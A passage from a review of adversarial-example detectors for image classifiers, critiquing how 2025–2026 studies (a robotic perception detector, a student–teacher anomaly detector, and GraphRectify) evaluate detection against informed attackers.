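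The halved distance also matters, because robustness up to 4/255 is considerably easier to achieve than robustness up to 8/255. The option of rejecting images therefore has some value. The theorem covers every possible perturbation within the limit, including those that only an informed attacker would find. It doesn't limit how often a detector can catch ordinary PGD, so a 99% detection rate against unaware attackers is consistent with it.

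### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work still doesn't follow the rules of 2017. In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026) propose a detector for robots that label every pixel of a scene. They name informed attacks as a motivation but report results only for FGSM. Their main table shows how much FGSM harms the labelling, and they give no detection rate at a stated false alarm rate. In the first ten rounds of training, validation accuracy is always 0.7 or 1.0 for one network, and 0.7 in every round but one (0.3) for the other, as one would expect with only a handful of images. These results are not enough to tell whether the detector works.

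In a more careful study, the Leiden master's thesis *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, Rojas (2025) trains several small networks to imitate the features of a larger one on clean images. The imitation should fail on adversarial images, so the detector scores each image by how large the failure is. Rojas compared this detector with three others, including local intrinsic dimensionality and Mahalanobis distance, on four image collections. Against an informed attacker, only his detector held on two of the collections, and all four failed on the other two. He expects the method to work mainly on strong perturbations and would leave faint ones to other defences. His informed attack combines fooling the classifier and evading the detector in a single weighted sum, which Bryniarski and colleagues found unreliable, so the two successes need to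 be confirmed with a different attack.

Defenders also sometimes replace their classifiers, and a detector that relies on the old classifier's features may not work with the new one. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, tested for this on three datasets of small images, with four informed attacks and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The figures are average areas under the ROC curve.

| Detector for the new classifier | All cases | ResNet18 replaced by MobileNetV2 |
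|---|---|---|
| Old detector, not adapted | 0.299 | 0.141 |
| New detector, trained from scratch | 0.840 | 0.781 |
| Old detector, adapted with GraphRectify | 0.877 | 0.850 |

An area of 0.299 is much worse than guessing. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attribute this to the mismatch between the two classifiers' features, but the attack probably contributes too. If a detector already can't distinguish adversarial images from clean ones, an attacker who lowers the adversarial images' scores will push them below those of the clean images.

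GraphRectify keeps the part of the old detector that relates features from different layers, and trains small networks to adapt the new classifier's features to it. This worked better than training a detector from scratch when at least 5% of the training data was available. With 1%, training from scratch scored slightly higher (0.789 against 0.764). The adapted detector must run both the old and new classifiers on every image.

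There are reasons to doubt the areas of 0.84 and 0.88 against informed attackers, which would be remarkable after the results of previous years. All four attacks gave the classifier and the detector the same fixed weight, as in the test of PACA. The adapted detector also did worst against FGSM, with an area of 0.836, and best against the attack with the most steps, with 0.912. An attack with a hundred steps should be at least as good at evading a detector as an attack with one. Perhaps FGSM fooled the classifier less often and so left more images that looked clean. Or the longer attacks may have used their extra steps against the classifier, which they had already fooled, instead of the detector.
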